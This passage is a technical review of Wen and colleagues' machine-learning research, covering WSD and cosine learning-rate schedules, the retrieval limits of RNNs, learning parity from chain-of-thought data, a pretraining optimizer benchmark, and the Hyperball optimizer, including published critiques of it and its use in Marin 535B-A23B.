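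Other Marin results are less favourable to WSD. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compares schedules and concludes, "Cosine is best. High LR is important. WSD isn't terrible." WSD may also have a drawback that does not show up in the pretraining loss. Early versions of Marin 8B followed instructions badly after fine-tuning, so the team trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, as Marin's *Experiment 950* describes. All three reached a similar loss, but the WSD model had the largest weights. After fine-tuning, it averaged 0.57 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, against 0.88 for a cosine schedule with the same peak learning rate and 1.10 for one with a lower peak.

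Each average comes from only four fine-tuning runs, and the scores of the WSD and high-rate cosine models overlap. Marin's explanation is still plausible, because larger weights need larger updates before the model's behaviour changes, and a higher fine-tuning rate had already fixed many of the problems with Marin 8B. Hyperball, the later method from Wen and colleagues, keeps the size of the weight matrices fixed.

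### What recurrent networks cannot retrieve

A transformer keeps information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and keeps only a state of fixed size, so it needs much less memory for long texts. Newer designs such as Mamba revived interest in RNNs as a replacement for transformers. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) asked in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* whether RNNs could match transformers by using chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wen and Xingyu Dang are joint first authors.

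They proved that chain-of-thought lets RNNs solve more problems, under a standard assumption from complexity theory. But it doesn't help with in-context retrieval, which means finding an item in the text that the model has read. Suppose an RNN reads 1,000 random bits and then a question about one of them. If its state holds only 100 bits, many different strings must lead to the same state. Any two of those strings differ in at least one bit, and the RNN will give the same answer about that bit for both, so one answer will be wrong. Writing more steps cannot recover the difference, since the RNN computes every step from that same state. A transformer of constant size can attend to the right position.

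The limit grows in proportion to the size of the state, so an RNN can still retrieve from short texts. It also affects problems that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a network of points and links is a tree, with exactly one path between any two points. In one example, each point has a bit and is linked to hub A if the bit is 0 and to hub B if it is 1. Adding a link between two neighbouring points joins the two clusters into a tree if their bits differ, and creates a loop if they are equal. To answer correctly for any added link, the RNN would have to store nearly all the bits.

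Wen and colleagues found two fixes. The first lets the RNN search its own text with regular expressions, the search patterns used by programmers. The second adds a single transformer layer at the end of the network. With either fix and chain-of-thought, a small RNN can carry out any polynomial-time computation. It records each change to its working memory in the text and later looks up the most recent value.

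Experiments with small models on the tree problem agreed with the theory. Mamba with chain-of-thought got rapidly worse as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points, while Mamba with one added transformer layer performed about as well as a transformer. The team also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. It kept 350 questions that every model could answer from those two paragraphs alone, then mixed in up to six other paragraphs. Mamba's accuracy dropped the most, while the accuracy of a hybrid with four attention layers dropped much less. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all the models were stable, so text length was not the cause.

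The proofs concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training would find that setting. Regular-expression search is also more useful for identifying the problem than as a practical solution, because no training data for it existed. The hybrid is the practical option, and several teams were already building such models in 2024.

### Learning parity from worked steps

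The last of the three ICLR papers, *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), is about how many examples a transformer needs to learn a problem that it can represent. The problem is parity, which means determining whether the bits at k secret positions, out of n, have an odd or an even sum. Wen's cryptography paper used the same problem with noise added. Wen and Huaqing Zhang are joint first authors of the ICLR paper.

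Parity is hard to learn because knowing k − 1 of the k secret bits does not help predict the result, so the gradient does not indicate which positions matter. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with limited memory, trained on a fixed number of passes through the data, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k, even though a transformer within the same size limit can represent the solution.

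Chain-of-thought data adds the running result after each secret bit. If the string is 01010 and the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the steps are 0, 1 and 0, and the last is the answer. Each step now depends on the previous one and a single bit of the input. That bit is the only one that correlates with the next step, so gradient updates concentrate attention on it. The proof shows that, for a simplified one-layer transformer, the number of examples needed then grows almost in proportion to n, and nearly all the attention ends up on the correct position. In the bracket paper, equally good models had very different attention patterns, whereas here the worked steps and the chosen starting weights lead training to a readable one.

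In experiments with 100 bits, a small standard transformer learned parity with as many as 100 secret positions when its training data included the steps. Without the steps, it failed to learn parity with four secret positions within the limit of ten million examples. Transformers can also learn without the steps if the data is repeated, but this is slow. With 20 bits, six secret positions and 10,000 examples, most succeeded within 1,000 passes over the data, compared with five passes when the steps were included. Strangely, one model that learned from 50,000 repeated examples failed with a million.

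The steps in this data reveal the secret positions one at a time, which makes learning much easier. The result therefore applies to learning from worked solutions and does not explain how a model could discover useful steps by itself. The evidence from real models is also indirect. On school mathematics problems, attention in the language model Qwen2-7B was more concentrated when the text included worked solutions, and even more so in a version trained further on mathematics. This matches the theory, but the team did not test whether the concentration caused better learning on those problems.

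## Testing and redesigning optimizers for pretraining

An optimizer determines the direction in which a model's weights move at each training step, while the learning rate schedule sets how far they move. Most developers of language models have long used AdamW, even though researchers kept proposing new optimizers that reportedly trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and three co-authors tested those reports in 2025, and their findings led Wen to work on a new method, Hyperball.

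### AdamW and Muon

AdamW treats every weight separately. For each one it keeps two running averages, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and applies the update

w(t+1) = w(t) − η m / (√v + ε) − η λ w(t)

As before, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes a weight whose gradient is always 0.001 move about as fast as one whose gradient is always 10.

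Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole weight matrix at once. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. Muon averages the gradient over many steps, then sets the result's non-zero singular values to 1 so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update.

A gradient matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has singular values of 9, for what the two inputs have in common, and 1, for the difference between them. AdamW's first step would turn all four entries into 1, so the update would respond only to what the inputs have in common. Muon would produce the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give both directions equal weight. Muon is one of several matrix-based optimizers, along with Soap, Kron and Scion.

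### The 2025 benchmark

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin, the project behind Wen's optimizer research, in 2024 to build a fully open model that could match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that publishes its code, data and methods as well as its models. Marin joined the organisation Open Athena in 2025 and grew from one full-time employee to ten within about a year.

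Wen is first author of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2026), which compares AdamW with ten other optimizers. The paper was released in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. Wen and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. At 8 times the ratio, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trains on roughly 190 billion tokens.

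Wen and coauthors suspected that many reported speedups came from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had trained AdamW with a recipe taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a gain as large as many new optimizers had reported over AdamW. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

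Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, on models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters. They extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from those of smaller models, so the results at that size depend partly on how good the extrapolation was.

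They measured speedup in tokens. If AdamW needs 130 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 100 billion, the speedup is 1.3. After tuning, the optimizers that treat each weight separately were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW. The matrix-based optimizers did better, but their advantage shrank from as much as 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also do more computation per step, though a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%. A token speedup of 1.1 could therefore save very little running time.

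The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon led at lower data-to-parameter ratios, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Loss curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate decayed, so comparing optimizers halfway through training could give the wrong ranking. This fits the river valley picture, in which a high learning rate can hide progress until the decay.

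Semenov and colleagues ran a similar benchmark around the same time and found that two variants of AdamW, Mars and AdEMAMix, outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the number of tokens used to compute each gradient. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and Mars and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise.

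This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Semenov and colleagues also trained larger models with batches of a million tokens, where batch size should matter much less. Wen and colleagues suggest that differences in tuning explain those results. They used learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the other study, and tuned Muon's rate for the embedding layers separately. They describe their investigation of the discrepancy as initial.

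### What weight decay does

In an earlier blog version of the Hyperball paper, Wen, Dang and colleagues write that they had been looking for a way to keep Muon's speedup from shrinking at larger scales. Their solution, Hyperball, replaces weight decay, which they argue does something different from what its name suggests.

Transformers repeatedly normalize their intermediate results. As a consequence, multiplying every entry of certain weight matrices by the same positive number has little or no effect on the output. The loss is then scale invariant:

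L(cW) = L(W) for every c > 0

One can think of a matrix as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The arrow's length is the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the loss is scale invariant, it depends only on the arrow's direction, so training lowers it by turning the arrow. An update of a given size turns a short arrow more than a long one.

Weight decay controls the length, and through it the speed of turning. In the simplest case, every update u has the same length U and is at right angles to W, whose length is R. Weight decay shortens W to (1 − ηλ)R, and the update then adds ηU sideways. By Pythagoras' theorem,

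(new length)² = (1 − ηλ)² R² + η² U²

A short matrix grows, because the update adds more than the decay removes, and a long one shrinks. The length settles where the two effects balance and the new length equals R:

R² (2ηλ − η²λ²) = η² U²

Since ηλ is very small, its square can be dropped, which leaves

R ≈ U √(η / 2λ)

For small angles, the turn in radians is about the sideways step divided by the length, or ηU / R. Substituting R gives

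turn per step ≈ √(2ηλ)

The turn does not depend on the size of the update or the initial size of the matrix. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.1, it is about 0.045 radians, or 2.6 degrees, per step. Real optimizers average gradients over many steps, so successive updates point in similar directions and build up a larger matrix, which turns more slowly. Wen and colleagues' fuller formula for AdamW gives about 0.6 degrees per step for the same settings when the gradient average keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. Their derivation treats the gradients as random noise, which is a strong simplification.

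The theory predicts that two runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay should learn at the same speed. Wen and colleagues tested this by training one AdamW model with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.2, and another with 0.004 and 0.1. The loss curves nearly overlapped, although the attention matrices they measured had about twice the norm in the second run.

They also compared training with and without weight decay. The run with decay had a higher loss at first but a lower one at the end. Without decay, the matrices kept growing, so their direction changed more and more slowly. In the river valley picture, the run with decay took larger steps, bouncing more between the walls but travelling further along the floor.

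The idea that weight decay works this way in normalized networks goes back at least to 2017. Wen and colleagues describe their analysis as closest to work by Atli Kosson and colleagues on "rotational equilibrium". Wen's group proposes setting this rotation directly.

### The Hyperball update

Hyperball is a wrapper, so it can be added to an existing optimizer. It fixes each matrix at its initial length R and rescales every update to that length too:

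V = R u / ‖u‖

W(t+1) = R (W(t) − η V) / ‖W(t) − η V‖

Here u is the base optimizer's update, and the double bars denote length. The method is called MuonH when the base optimizer is Muon and AdamH when it is Adam.

Suppose a matrix has just two entries, (1, 0), and the normalized update is (0, 1). Subtracting the update with a learning rate of 0.1 gives (1, −0.1), which has a length of about 1.005. Dividing by that length gives (0.995, −0.0995), so the vector has turned by 5.7 degrees and kept its original length. If it had grown to length 2, the same sideways step would have turned it by only 2.9 degrees.

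The learning rate is now almost the only thing that determines how far the matrix turns at each step. Weight decay is no longer needed, because shrinking the matrix does not change its direction and the rescaling would immediately undo the shrinkage. Developers have one fewer setting to tune. The turn also changes as soon as the learning rate does, whereas with weight decay the matrix's length can take hundreds of steps to adjust.

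In experiments with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that MuonH gave a token-equivalent speedup of 20 to 30% over training with weight decay. The best learning rate also varied less between model sizes, by a factor of about 1.4 compared with 2 to 4 for weight decay, which is useful because developers usually tune on small models and then train a large one only once. At 8 billion parameters, Hyperball's loss was 0.04 lower, but the team had chosen the settings by hand, which makes this comparison much weaker evidence than the tuned ones by the standards of their own benchmark.

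The paper also reports that Hyperball had no advantage over a strong baseline on modded-nanogpt, a public benchmark in which contributors try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. MuonH needed 3,325 steps without weight decay, exactly as many as tuned Muon with weight decay.

### Is it only the step size?

In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (July 2026) examined where MuonH's advantage comes from. Their co-author Jiaye Teng was joint first author with Wen on the benign overfitting paper. They noticed that MuonH often starts behind Muon with weight decay and overtakes it later. They calculated that the part of each update that only lengthens or shortens the matrix, which Hyperball removes, had little direct effect on this reversal.

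Xiao and colleagues then tried to make each optimizer reproduce the other's loss curve. They recorded MuonH's effective step size throughout training and adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate to match it at every step. Ordinary Muon's loss curve became much more like MuonH's, and the reverse experiment also worked. They conclude that Hyperball mostly acts as a hidden learning rate schedule and does not find better directions.

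*Puro-2B*, a technical report from Tsinghua on training a small model cheaply, gives unusually clear numbers for the same effect. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained three versions of a model with 170 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Muon, with the learning rate schedule from the MuonH recipe | 3.073 |
| Muon, with its effective step size matched to MuonH | 3.030 |
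| MuonH | 3.029 |

Matching the step size closed almost the entire gap. The run in the first row was an untuned baseline that reused a schedule designed for MuonH, so 0.044 overstates what a developer would gain by switching.

These findings fit Hyperball's theory quite well, since Wen and colleagues also describe weight decay as controlling how fast the weights turn. They weaken any suggestion that fixing the length improves the direction of the updates. But the matched runs required recalculating ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step from the current sizes of the weights and updates. Hyperball gets the same control from a simple formula, so it could still be the more practical choice.

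Even with that control, a developer still has to work out which schedule to use. Xiao and colleagues tried schedules that reduced the learning rate sooner. With one of these schedules, MuonH took 3,150 steps on modded-nanogpt, compared with 3,175 with another contributor's schedule. In other tests, faster progress at the start led to a worse result later, and ordinary Muon could overtake MuonH. Their experiments cover only dense models and variants of Muon.

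### Does the learning rate transfer?

The other main criticism preceded the June 2026 paper and was based on the earlier blog version. In March 2026, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* compared MuonH with ordinary Muon after tuning both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay. On a model with 208 million parameters, MuonH reached a loss of 2.475 and Muon reached 2.479. The difference is very small, although MuonH required a simpler search.

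The blog version had also reported that settings transfer across widths and depths, but the March experiments contradict this for depth. As the models grew from 8 to 24 layers, with width increasing in proportion, MuonH's best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008. The proposed reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total and Hyperball gives every layer's update a fixed relative size, so the combined change grows with depth. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the depth, and adjusting each layer's output to match, kept the best rate between 0.014 and 0.016.

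The best learning rate also fell with the amount of data, in proportion to the number of tokens to the power −0.32, so ten times as much data calls for roughly half the rate. Without these corrections, an error that hardly mattered on small models wasted a lot of compute on large ones. In the largest comparison, at 3.8 billion parameters, plain MuonH was only 0.70 times as compute-efficient as Muon, while MuonH with the corrections was 1.58 times as efficient. Muon's settings were adjusted for model size but not for the amount of data, so part of corrected MuonH's advantage may come from the extra correction.

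The disagreement over transfer is partly about degree. In their June paper, Wen and colleagues claim that transfer is better than with weight decay, not that it is perfect, and the factor of 1.4 they report shows some drift. Their revision of October 27, 2026, does not cite or reply to Xiao and colleagues or the March paper.

### From Puro-2B to Marin 535B

Developers have adopted Hyperball despite these doubts. One example is Puro-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Its best version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using consumer graphics cards, at an estimated computing cost of under $6,900. In matched runs at five model sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues estimated that tuned Muon needed 19% more compute than their MuonH recipe to reach the same loss. That is just below the 20 to 30% that Wen and colleagues reported. The matched runs used 20 tokens per parameter,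 while Puro-2B used about 700. The comparison is not fully independent, because Kaifeng Lyu is an author of both *Puro-2B* and the Hyperball paper.

Marin has taken the method much further. Its Delphi models already used AdamH without weight decay, according to *About Delphi*, a model description on the hosting service FriendliAI. Marin's largest model, Marin 535B-A23B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. A gift from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation paid for the computing, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the expected end of pretraining. The run finished on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens, as Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

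The run used MuonH for most matrices and AdamH for the output matrix, which turns the model's final internal state into token predictions. It used plain Adam for several other parts, including the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. The team had first used Hyperball for the embedding as well, and it seemed to work. But when they raised the embedding's learning rate in a small test model, the largest gradient spike grew from about 6 times the median to about 60 times at a 1.2-fold increase and about 700 times at a 1.4-fold increase.

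Fixing the output matrix did not completely stabilize its outputs. A separate set of scaling factors just before it kept growing, so the team retained an additional penalty in the loss. The recipe's formula makes the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.346, close to the March paper's exponent of 0.32, and lowers it further for wider models. The run used a short warmup followed by a linear decay instead of WSD-S.

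Two earlier Marin models, with 67 and 129 billion parameters, had finished within 1% of their predicted loss without any spikes. Dial treats this as the main reason to stay close to their design. It is good evidence that MuonH can be part of a stable recipe at this scale, but it doesn't show that ordinary Muon would have done worse. A full comparison would have required training a second 535-billion-parameter model, but the schedule allowed only about 80 days of training on 768 GPUs. The largest tuned comparison, at 3.8 billion parameters, used about 1/400 of the compute of the 535B run, by the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

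Wen's clearest contribution to the run is the method itself. Hall credits Larry Dial with leading work on the model and training recipe, including the choice of optimizer. It is unclear whether Wen also worked on the run directly.
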